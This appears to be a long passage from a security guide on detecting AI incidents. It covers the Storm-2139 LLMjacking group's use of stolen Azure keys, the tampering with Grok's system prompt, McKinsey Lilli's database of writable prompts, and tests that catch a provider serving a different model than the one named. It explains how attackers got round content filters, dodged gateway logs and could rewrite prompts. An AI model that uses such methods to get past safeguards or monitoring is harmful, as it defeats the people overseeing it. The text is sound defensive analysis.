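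The location a request comes from is another clue, but Azure keeps the detailed resource logs that record it only after the customer creates a diagnostic setting. Even then, Graeber found that the log includes only part of the IP address of someone using an API key. That part would often be enough to show that the request came from an unfamiliar network. An insurer whose assistant runs on a few known servers could keep a baseline of their addresses and alert on any others. In the Storm-2139 case, the customer would probably have seen the address of the group's proxy or of the relay service in front of it, not that of the person who typed the prompt.

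The prompts themselves are harder to get. The default logs leave out inputs and outputs, according to Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration*, and fuller logging requires Azure's API Management service, a gateway between the application and the model. But the gateway records only the traffic that goes through it, so unless the company has blocked direct access, a thief with the key and the model's address can keep requests out of the gateway's log by sending them straight to Azure.

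A victim may notice the cost first. The thieves used up balances that customers had paid for, and in *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026) advises companies to have both security and finance staff review unexpected increases in AI spending. If only finance staff see the bill, they may attribute the increase to a popular new product.

Finally, the customer may get an email from Microsoft, which notifies customers when it confirms enough abusive behaviour on their accounts. Customers usually have a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access, and Microsoft tells them to be ready to respond to avoid an interruption of service. To a company whose key has been stolen, the email would look like an accusation that it made the images itself. The email needs to reach the SOC quickly because it may be the only warning about the content being generated.

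### What only Microsoft could see

According to the complaint, Azure OpenAI stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and authorised Microsoft employees could read the records that the monitoring system had flagged. An investigator who began on 26 July could therefore look back no further than 26 June.

It is unclear whether that still holds. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) pointed out on 22 February that the sentence about 30 days had disappeared from the company's privacy page. Five days later, Microsoft used the same sentence in the amended complaint. A post on Microsoft's community site describes a narrower practice, in which the company may capture a sample of prompts and outputs after its software flags a possible violation. A sample could confirm that abuse took place without showing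 its full extent.

Some customers have no such record. Companies with highly confidential data can apply to have storage and human review switched off, and Microsoft then keeps none of their prompts or outputs. An insurer that handles medical files might well do this. If somebody stole its key, neither the insurer nor Microsoft could later read what the thief had asked for. Microsoft also warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human review.

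Microsoft could also look for the same tool using several companies' keys, while each victim could see only its own traffic. Comparing traffic across customers matters most when thieves spread their requests thinly, as in the retailer's case.

### LLMjacking from 2024 to 2026

Storm-2139 engaged in LLMjacking, the unauthorised use of someone else's large language model or other AI service, often for resale. Morin, a strategist at the cloud security company Sysdig, dates the first reports to May 2024. In the early cases, thieves stole cloud credentials, checked which AI services the victim had enabled and tried to use them. Some later put reverse proxies in front of many stolen accounts, much as Storm-2139 did, so that buyers could use them without seeing the credentials.

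An attacker with full cloud credentials can do more than one with only a key to a model. CyberInsider, reporting on Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to enable models that the victim had not turned on. Some of these attacks cost the victim more than $100,000 a day. Enabling a model is a configuration change, which a SOC can detect in addition to the rise in use.

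By early 2026, access to AI services was being resold through a marketplace. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a campaign that their company, Pillar Security, observed with honeypots (decoy servers set up to attract attackers). A network of bots scanned the internet for exposed AI services. Other machines tested what the bots had found, on average two to eight hours after a scan. The marketplace then sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price.

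The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. This measures how actively attackers were searching for targets, not how many companies they stole from. The figure may also include some traffic from a separate campaign against servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. That campaign accounted for 60 per cent of all attack traffic by late January. Pillar sells protection against such attacks, but it is hard to dispute that an AI server open to the internet without a password will attract attackers within hours.

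Most of the weaknesses in Pillar's report came from companies running models on their own servers without requiring credentials. Unlike in the Azure case, no cloud provider classifies the prompts or stores them for review, so the company has to collect all the evidence itself. Cohen and Fogel suggest two alerts that a SOC could write without knowledge of AI: one for login attempts with placeholder keys such as "test-token", and one for a single address that tries several kinds of AI software in turn. Developers may use placeholder keys in their own tests, so the first alert would work best on traffic from outside the company.

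### After the key is revoked

Revoking a key stops anyone from using it, including the customer's own applications, which then need a new one, but it doesn't affect other keys. Microsoft revoked the first key in July, but the group kept using stolen credentials until September. In the complaint, Microsoft says the abuse would have lasted longer if it had not invalidated and replaced the affected customers' credentials. A customer could have revoked and replaced its own keys on the first day if it had known about the theft and had a list of the applications that used them. Microsoft recommends that customers replace keys regularly or sign in through Entra ID instead.

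Revoking a stolen key does not show what the thieves generated with it. The thieves themselves may have had the fullest record, because their proxy logged prompts and filter results and saved the images. Microsoft could ask a court to secure that infrastructure, but few victims of a stolen key would try. Content Credentials, metadata that Microsoft attaches to AI images, also helped investigators trace many of the images they found. However, the group's system could strip this metadata, and as the complaint describes it, the metadata identifies Azure OpenAI as the source of an image but not the customer whose key was used. A customer that wanted to know what had been generated with its key would have had to ask Microsoft before the stored prompts expired.

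The details in Microsoft's complaint suggest that the thieves did not switch off customers' filters, although Microsoft's public statements are confusing on this point. Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, writes that the group sought to "purposely alter the capabilities of those services", which could mean that it did. The complaint describes tools that manipulated individual requests, redirected the output and tried to prevent the rewriting of prompts. Azure's keys are for requests to models, while creating resources and deploying models go through the control plane. Microsoft does not allege that anyone changed a customer's stored filter settings, so this was closer to a jailbreak with stolen access than to the removal of a safeguard.

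A victim should still check the activity log, which should show changes made through the control plane, and compare the current filters and deployments with the approved ones. It should also look for uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs because, according to the complaint, these are on the same side of Azure as ordinary requests, where a key might work. One of the automatic metrics counts hours of fine-tuning, and any figure above zero would be suspicious at a company that never fine-tunes.

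How far the team has to search depends on what the thief stole. If the thief took full cloud credentials, the team has to assume the thief could have changed anything those credentials allowed. Even an API key may permit some changes, which is why Elastic has a rule on Bedrock API keys. An Azure customer that replaces the stolen key and finds the settings intact can be reasonably confident that the safeguards are back to normal, even if it never learns what the thief used the model to make.

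## The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in May 2025

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered questions about baseball and television with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI later confirmed that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation. Unlike Storm-2139, which needed stolen keys to reach Azure's models, this person apparently needed only the access that came with their job.

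### From the change to the statement

Grok replies publicly to users who tag its account on X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced in full, xAI said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not publish the new wording.

The effect was easy to notice in Grok's replies to unrelated questions. Grok made remarks about white farmers when one user asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and when another asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It raised the same subject when Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?", Newsday (2025) reported.

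New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Daily Beast found that most of the replies had disappeared from X by Wednesday afternoon, and Newsday also dates the fixes to Wednesday. The Decoder says xAI restored the earlier version of the prompt, but xAI did not say when. xAI released its statement late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

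Restoring the prompt may not have fixed the problem. On Thursday Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this could be a side effect of the same change, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream accounts. Four days later, xAI had still not said whether the two were connected. If the old prompt was back in place by that Thursday, the answer had some other cause. Meghnagi and colleagues advise rerunning a standing set of tests after any repair to address this kind of doubt.

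### Who noticed first

No public account shows that an internal alert fired before users noticed. xAI did not explain in its statement how it found out. It promised a team to handle bad answers "not caught by automated systems", which implies that it had some automated checks on Grok's answers and that they missed these. An alert may have fired without xAI mentioning it, but xAI was facing so much criticism that it had good reason to mention one.

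Users noticed the change because it was clumsy. Golbeck thought somebody had hard-coded the response and "made a mistake", so it came up far more often than intended. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have attracted much less attention, and anyone who did notice might have blamed Grok's training.

In February 2025, users had caught an earlier change in a different way, by reading Grok's system prompt, which xAI did not hide at the time. Several people saw that it now contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change once people pointed it out.

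Babuschkin was half right to take this as a sign that "the system is working as it should". Openness allowed outsiders to find the instruction, but only after it had begun to affect the answers people received, and xAI depended on those outsiders to look.

Few companies could depend on their users to notice such a change. An insurer's claims assistant might have a few hundred users, all staff who see only their own conversations, and its system prompt is probably confidential. The insurer could instead send its assistant canary prompts, a fixed set of test questions repeated at regular intervals. Since the May fault affected answers on almost any subject, a handful of canary prompts about sport or television would probably have exposed it within one or two rounds. Canary prompts would have been much less likely to expose the February change, unless one happened to be about who spreads misinformation.

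### An insider with working access

The phrase "rogue employee", which became attached to the May incident, came from one of Grok's own replies. xAI's statement does not say who made the change, only that the company's review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Newsday attributes the change to an employee, and xAI's promise to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review suggests the same. No account mentions a stolen password or a break-in.

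This makes the case one of change control, the practice of ensuring that nobody alters a live system without approval. Most of what a SOC watches for would have been absent, since the person presumably signed in normally and had permission to edit the prompt. The time of the edit is also a poor clue, because 3:15 a.m. in California is 11:15 a.m. in London and many companies have engineers in both places. The edit was an incident because it broke company policy, which an analyst could not tell from the log alone.

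xAI seems to have had much of what such an analyst would need. It could time the change to within minutes, which suggests a log. It had a review process, and so presumably a reviewed version of the prompt, and it had an earlier text to restore. The missing part, as far as anyone outside can tell, was a rule that connected the log to the reviews.

In triage, an analyst normally rings the administrator who made the change, but an insider who deliberately made an unauthorised one will say that everything is fine. For prompt changes, the analyst therefore needs a second person to ring, such as the prompt's owner or the reviewer named on the approval.

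She should not ask the model for its prompt either, because chatbots make things up. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a purported text of its altered prompt that fitted its behaviour, but Platformer warned against trusting Grok in particular. The reliable copy is in the system that sends the prompt to the model.

### Review, separation of duties and a check on the live prompt

xAI has not disclosed how the person got round the review. Perhaps the review was a rule that people were expected to follow, while the software let any engineer with access publish a prompt directly. Or perhaps the software did enforce it, but some people could override it. In the first case the remedy is to make publication impossible without an approval. In the second, the company has to cut the list of people with override rights and raise an alert each time one of them uses those rights.

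Required review, in which a second person reads a change before it goes live, would have given xAI a chance to stop both the February and the May instructions, because each was a few lines of plain English that a colleague could have questioned. Review works less well for a long prompt in which the effect of one sentence depends on the others.

Separation of duties makes the review hard to bypass. The engineer who writes a change cannot approve it, and only the deployment pipeline, which accepts only approved text, can write to the live system. A single insider then has to persuade a colleague to approve the change, steal a colleague's account or tamper with the pipeline. Companies usually keep an emergency route for urgent fixes, which tends to weaken this protection. A reasonable compromise is to let an on-call engineer publish a fix alone at night, provided that the SOC gets an alert at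 once and somebody reviews the text in the morning.

The last of these controls is meant for cases where the others have failed. A small program reads the live prompt every few minutes, computes its checksum and compares it with the checksum of the approved text. If xAI had run this check every five minutes, an alert could have reached the night shift by about 3:20 a.m. on 14 May. The mismatch alone would have justified restoring the approved version, saving a copy of the altered one and suspending the editor's access until someone could explain the change. The night shift could have taken these steps without judging the politics of the new text.

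This check should also raise fewer alerts than the Bedrock rules. If the pipeline adds each new checksum to the approved list just before it publishes the prompt, authorised changes raise almost no alerts. The people who can edit the prompt must not be able to edit the list, and the program has to ignore parts of the prompt that legitimately change between requests, such as the date or the user's name.

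MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, an engineering article about the incident, recommends treating a prompt like a model by releasing it gradually and using measurements to decide when to roll it back. With a gradual release, an approved but harmful prompt might reach one user in a hundred before somebody withdraws it. This helps less against an insider, because a person who can skip the review can probably skip the gradual release too.

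### xAI's remedies and the later incidents

xAI announced three measures in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that the automated systems missed.

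The next serious incident came within eight weeks, on 8 July, when Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before and had restored retired instructions, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI's head of legal affairs later told members of Congress that it was an "unintended update" and "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported. Nobody at xAI claimed this time that an employee had evaded review, and the company appears to have released the update itself without realising what it contained.

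The published prompts did not help, because the sentence about political correctness never appeared in their GitHub history, as the software developer Simon Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI was updating that collection by hand, and he urged the company to automate updates whenever a new prompt went live. A checksum comparison could also have missed the old instructions. If the program had checked only the main prompt file, and the instructions entered at a later step, the file would have matched its approved version all night. The program therefore has to check the finished text that the model receives.

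The timing also raises doubts about the monitoring team. xAI says it observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. A team working through the night should have had the best chance of catching the problem before morning, although there may have been few bad replies by then. It is also unclear whether the team existed yet. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that Grok's account said on the same day that xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited X's users with helping it to identify problems quickly, which suggests that the public had again discovered the problem.

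Recovery was also harder in July than in May, when xAI could undo a single unauthorised edit by restoring the old text. In July, its engineers took the bot offline and ran experiments on the instructions to find which lines were responsible.

The added checks are the hardest of the three to assess because xAI does not seem to have described them. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a group of American lawmakers asked the company which checks it had introduced. xAI does not appear to have blamed an unauthorised prompt change for any incident since, which could mean that the checks work or that nobody has tried again. When Grok made false accusations against Musk in August 2026, the explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). If that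 is correct, the system prompt was intact and the misleading text came from elsewhere. However, the headline attributes the explanation to Grok, so it is about as reliable as the "rogue employee" explanation.

Other changes to Grok were deliberate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in early July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Another instruction that week called for "politically incorrect" answers. A New York Times analysis summarised by The Decoder found that by 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions tested. People may object strongly to such instructions, but a SOC has nothing to detect because the live prompt matches the approved one. Any objection has to come before approval, from a reviewer with the authority to refuse. A former xAI engineer,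 Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). No court has yet tested the claim. If it is true, requiring a second person to approve prompt changes at xAI would offer less protection than it appears to, because reviewers might fear being fired for objecting.

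Some behaviour does not come from the prompt, so comparing prompts would not reveal it. Grok 4, released in July 2025, tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI added a line to the published prompt to discourage this and noted there that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

Publishing the prompts still helps companies that build products on Grok. By November 2025 xAI's public collection included the text it inserts before API customers' requests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). A change to that text could alter a customer's product without leaving an entry in the customer's logs, but the customer's SOC can set an alert for changes to the public collection. The alert works only if xAI keeps the collection up to date. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did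 not make such an alert possible for their leading models at the time. Members of Congress also asked the Pentagon, which had bought a version of Grok, what prevented unauthorised changes to it, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025).

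## McKinsey's Lilli and system prompts that could be rewritten

The person who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 apparently worked at xAI. In March 2026, a security company reported that an outsider could have rewritten the system prompts of Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI assistant, because the database that held them was exposed to the internet. Nobody has reported an actual rewrite. The case matters to a SOC because such a change would have bypassed the release process, where most companies look for changes.

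### Nine days from discovery to publication

McKinsey launched its AI platform, Lilli, in 2023. Staff use it to search the firm's research and analyse documents, and they send it more than 500,000 prompts a month, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. CodeWall sells automated security testing. Its founder, Paul Price, is also its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

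On 28 February, CodeWall's testing agent, an AI system that looks for security flaws without human direction, found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints. Twenty-two of them required no login. One had an SQL injection flaw, so text in a request could run as a command on the database. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours, and Price told The Stack that the AI usage cost $20.

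CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey's security chief replied, and the firm closed the open endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March, and McKinsey issued a statement two days later.

### What CodeWall showed and what McKinsey confirmed

CodeWall makes two claims about the prompts. It says the agent found 95 system prompt and model configurations, covering 12 types of model, "across the wider attack surface". It also says that Lilli's system prompts were in the database the agent had reached, so an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts". CodeWall does not say that it altered a prompt or tested whether it could. Later accounts merged the two claims. For example, Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes 95 prompts that were "fully writeable". That may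 be true, but CodeWall did not say that all 95 could be rewritten.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. The firm's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention prompts. The one open dispute is about the 728,000 files CodeWall counted. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk". CodeWall's evidence here consists of file names and download addresses.

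The published evidence is limited. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, notes that CodeWall released no screenshots or samples, and that its figures could be either records the agent retrieved or row counts. He also criticises CodeWall for not clearly distinguishing what the agent could reach from what it opened or took. In a Hacker News discussion, Price said a language model had written most of the factual content of CodeWall's post from the agent's findings. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* relies only on that post. However, Price says McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before publication, which makes a gross error about the prompts less likely.

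Several critics also object to calling this an AI hack. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, describes it as a familiar chain of web application flaws, and Willison called it a "run-of-the-mill SQL injection". They are right about how the system was breached. But D'Angelo adds that when a company keeps prompts as editable rows in a database, anyone who can write to the database can change how the assistant behaves, and McKinsey is not the only company with this arrangement. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe examining another large organisation's assistant after they read about Lilli. They found an administrator's password on an error page and could have used it to change the assistant's configuration and read every conversation. Malicious tampering with instructions does happen elsewhere. *Hidden AI instructions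 could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes software that rewrites a coding agent's trusted instructions to insert advertisements.

### Why a database write can escape notice

A change to an application's code normally goes through a repository, a review and a deployment pipeline, each of which keeps records. A prompt stored in a database can be changed without any of these steps because the application reads it while running. The new text takes effect at the next request or whenever the application refreshes its copy.

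The cloud logs behind the Bedrock rules wouldn't help much either. Google Cloud's *About pgAudit* explains that, for one of its database services, the ordinary cloud audit log covers administrative and maintenance operations. An extension, pgAudit, is needed to record the commands that run inside the database.

CodeWall goes further and says a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, since it depends on what the company logs. CodeWall doesn't name Lilli's database software, but if it were PostgreSQL, a widely used database, both could be right. PostgreSQL's pgAudit extension can record each change to a chosen table and the account that made it, according to AWS's *Using pgAudit to log database activity*. But its default setting is "none", according to AWS's *Reference for the pgAudit extension*, so a company that installs it without changing that setting gets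 no record of an altered prompt.

Even a complete audit log may never reach the SOC. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, 2025 guidance from several governments' cybersecurity agencies, loosely ranks database logs tenth of 14 categories and strongly discourages companies from sending every log to the SIEM. The volume explains why. If Lilli writes to the database once for each question and once for each answer, its 500,000 monthly prompts produce a million write records, or about 33,000 a day. Auditing only the table that contains the system prompts might produce a few dozen.

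The account name in those records may also mislead an analyst. Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, observes that the injected commands ran with the application's database privileges, so a malicious edit would appear under the same account as millions of legitimate writes. He recommends a separate, tightly restricted account for writing prompts. The SOC can then use a simple rule that fires when any other account writes to the prompt table, or tries to. If Lilli's search function had run under an account without that permission, the database would have rejected the edit, and the rejection could have triggered the alert.

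Like any log, the audit records have to go promptly to a server that the intruder cannot alter. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, when CodeWall's agent later reached a platform at Bain, another consulting firm, the activity log was in the database too.

### Comparing the prompt in use with the approved one

Defenders can detect a rewritten system prompt by finding the write in an audit log or by comparing the live prompt with an approved copy. The comparison works however the intruder made the change, even where database auditing is off.

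The insurer from the earlier examples would begin by putting its approved prompts into version control, which keeps every past version of a file and records who changed it. It needs an inventory that names an owner for each prompt and includes the settings D'Angelo lists alongside prompts, such as the rules for routing requests and retrieving documents. Version control fails here if product managers can still edit prompts on an administration page, because the repository soon goes out of date and every legitimate edit looks like tampering. Scale is another obstacle. CodeWall counted 384,000 AI assistants on Lilli, and if employees wrote the instructions for these themselves, no reviewer could approve them all. A company in that position could approve the shared prompt and treat the employees' additions as user input.

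Next, the deployment pipeline computes a hash of each approved prompt. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly write a different text with the same value. The insurer must store the hash somewhere the application's database account cannot write, which rules out the column next to the prompt. The pipeline could also sign the prompt with a secret key, which a database intruder would not have. An old prompt that the company had since withdrawn would still have a valid signature, so the check has to include the version.

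Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the approved text was sound. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measured this in systems where one AI model extracts the requirements of a task and passes them, signed, to other models. When the requirements were signed, tampering in transit led to no unsafe results. When the researchers corrupted the text before signing, unsafe results with gpt-oss-20b rose from 11.1 to 63.9 per cent. An insider who slips a sentence past the reviewer also gets a valid signature.

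The comparison can happen in two places, the database and the call to the model. A program can read the database row every few minutes, as in the check suggested for Grok, but it will miss an intruder who changes the prompt and restores it between reads. It can also miss that the application is still using a copy it loaded earlier. Checking the call is better because the application has to send the system prompt with every request, as *PromptCOS* (2025) notes. A gateway between the application and the model can hash the prompt each time and write the hash into the conversation log. All calls must go through the gateway, and the people and accounts that run the application must not control it.

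An intruder may reach a self-hosted model without going through the gateway. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with full control of the server who edits the system prompt in memory. It suggests watching for debugging tools that attach to the model's process and for unexpected configuration changes. Both signals come from server logs, which a SOC is more likely to collect already.

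A mismatch should raise one alert for each unfamiliar hash, not one for each call. Lilli averages about 700 prompts an hour, and that many identical alerts would overwhelm the night shift. The alert should show the approved and live texts side by side, the time of the first mismatch and the prompt owner's name. During a release, some servers will use the old prompt for a few minutes while others use the new one, so the gateway has to accept both during that time.

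The gateway could also block the call. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for AI agents, would let engineers reject a prompt whose hash is wrong and start logging the full request. But a stray space added by an editing tool also changes the hash, and blocking would then cut off the whole firm's access to the assistant. It seems sensible to run the check in alert-only mode until the false alarms stop, and to start blocking sooner for an assistant that can make payments or send email.

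### Prompts assembled for each request

Many applications have no single system prompt to hash. The insurer's assistant might combine a general template, a section for the claims department, the date, the handler's name and extracts from the customer's file, so the finished text and its hash are different every time.

The insurer can hash the fixed sections separately and have the gateway check that every required section is present, unaltered and in the right order. If the gateway didn't check for missing sections, an intruder could change a routing rule so that the assistant leaves out the section on human approval, and every remaining section would still match. For a stricter check, the gateway can rebuild the prompt from the approved template and the logged values, then compare the result with the actual prompt. The gateway then needs its own copy of the assembly code, which engineers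 must update with every release.

A hash can't verify the parts of a prompt that are supposed to vary. An intruder who can write to the database might put an instruction in the field for the handler's name or in a stored document. CodeWall says its agent also found 3.68 million document extracts that Lilli used to answer questions. The insurer can limit a name field to a few dozen characters and hash documents when it first stores them, but new documents arrive constantly and nobody reviews them as closely as a prompt.

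Agents complicate this because they write new prompts as they work. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes signing each prompt and linking it to the one it came from. A derived prompt inherits its parent's restrictions, so if the original denies access to passwords, the system refuses requests for them whatever the derived prompt contains. The proposal also has a model score how far a derived prompt has drifted from the original intent. This score is less reliable than the inherited restrictions because the model will sometimes misjudge the drift.

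### Restoring the prompt and finding the conversations

Before restoring anything, the team saves the altered prompt and the database logs, then closes the route the intruder used. If it restores the prompt first, the intruder can change it again. The team should restore the approved prompt from version control, not from a database backup. It also has to clear any copies of the altered prompt that the application keeps in memory and end open conversations, because earlier answers remain in the model's input and may lead it to give similar ones.

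The team still has to find everyone who received an answer under the altered prompt. Wharton recommends asking after any such incident whether somebody altered the model's behaviour and whether the company needs to check its outputs again. If the gateway wrote a hash of the prompt into each log entry, one search for the altered prompt's hash returns every affected conversation. Without the hash, the team has to identify affected conversations by when they took place. The audit log may show the time of the edit, and comparing nightly backups can date it to within a day.

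The longer a system prompt stays altered, the more user prompts there are to review. At Lilli's average rate, an alert after five minutes leaves about 60 to review, and one after three weeks leaves 350,000. If nobody can date the change, the review period could extend back to when the flaw first appeared. Price says McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the Lilli flaw for more than two years. McKinsey has not said publicly whether it checked its system prompts for earlier changes.

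The search also requires stored conversations. Choda advises companies to limit how long they keep chat history, which reduces what a thief can steal but also how far back investigators can look. As a compromise, a company could delete the text on schedule but keep the user, time and prompt hash longer, so that it can at least warn the right people. An intruder with write access could also delete or edit the stored chats, so those fields belong in a separate log.

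The team can use the altered prompt to decide which answers to review first. If it changed only how the assistant values damaged cars, reviewers can set aside the questions about travel insurance. Asking the restored assistant the same questions proves little, because its answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. For decisions that matter, a person has to reread the answer and find out where it was used, including any customer letters a claims handler copied it into.

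## Finding out which model a service is running

The insurer can hash its own system prompt, but not the weights of a model it rents from a provider. Its application sends a prompt and a model name, and gets an answer back. The response usually repeats the model's name, but the provider's software fills in that field. Asking the model what it is would be no more reliable than asking it for its system prompt.

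Logs from the insurer's cloud account would show whether somebody there had pointed an endpoint to another model, but not what the provider runs under the approved name. Many companies buy access through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers, so they depend on both the gateway and the provider to run the right model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as reasons a gateway might run the wrong one. An intruder at either company could also switch the model. In all these cases, the customer has to check the model's answers for signs of a substitution.

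### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so a customer can't reliably tell from two answers whether they came from the same model. The customer can instead compare many answers from the service with many from a trusted copy of the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. They asked both the service and the trusted copy to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia, about ten times each. The test compares pairs of continuations of the same extract and counts the positions where they match. It adds the average count for pairs from the service to the average for pairs from the trusted copy, then subtracts twice the average for pairs with one continuation from each. The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same model, and a large result is unlikely to be due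 to chance.

In simulations with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting a model that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It detected every swap between unrelated models and about three-quarters of swaps between closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and all of Together AI's passed. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) A provider could fail without having swapped the model, because compressing the weights or implementing a setting differently also changes the answers. However, one Perplexity endpoint's answers differed from those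 of Meta's Llama model about as much as the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did.

Later work was less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test usually had less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting compression in smaller models. It also found large differences between copies of the same model from a reputable provider, which could cause false alarms.

### Swapped models among resellers

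Some of the strongest evidence of model swaps comes from "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models in countries where the makers do not sell them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

The researchers audited 24 endpoints at three of these services by fingerprinting, which is sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, two sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4, a small model that anyone can download. Another three endpoints matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official version's. A few of the eleven mismatches may be errors in the fingerprinting, because one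 endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, a substitution that would favour the customer.

To measure the error rates, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a different one. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the first group 3 per cent of the time and missed swaps 5 per cent of the time. The test by Gao and colleagues had a similar false alarm rate, 4.67 per cent, but missed 18.67 per cent of swaps.

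An endpoint can match the advertised model's fingerprint and still perform abnormally. All three services' Gemini 2.5 Flash endpoints matched that model, but they answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82 per cent for Google's own service. The cause is unknown, but it could be a hidden setting. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) reports that customers cannot see which reasoning parameters a gateway applies. A substituted model can also perform much like the advertised one on some tests. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that one service seemed to be selling as GPT-4o-mini, scored within two percentage points of the real GPT-4o-mini on science questions and fell well behind only in competition mathematics, so a customer who tested the service only with science questions would probably have noticed nothing.

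An insurer is unlikely to buy from such resellers, but an employee or contractor might use one without telling the SOC. The study excluded documented channels such as Azure OpenAI.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found discrepancies, in 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Its method uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including some that the model repeatedly gets wrong in the same way. In controlled tests, the method caught all 155 swaps and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model had not been swapped. But with only 16 comparisons, a method with a false alarm rate of 17 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising none. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the customer has collected reference answers from the official service.

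### Partial swaps and honest differences

A provider can save money by secretly sending one request in ten to a cheaper model and the rest to the model the customer requested. The customer can't detect this from any single answer. Honest providers also run the same model in different ways, usually without documenting how, and the customer has to allow for that.

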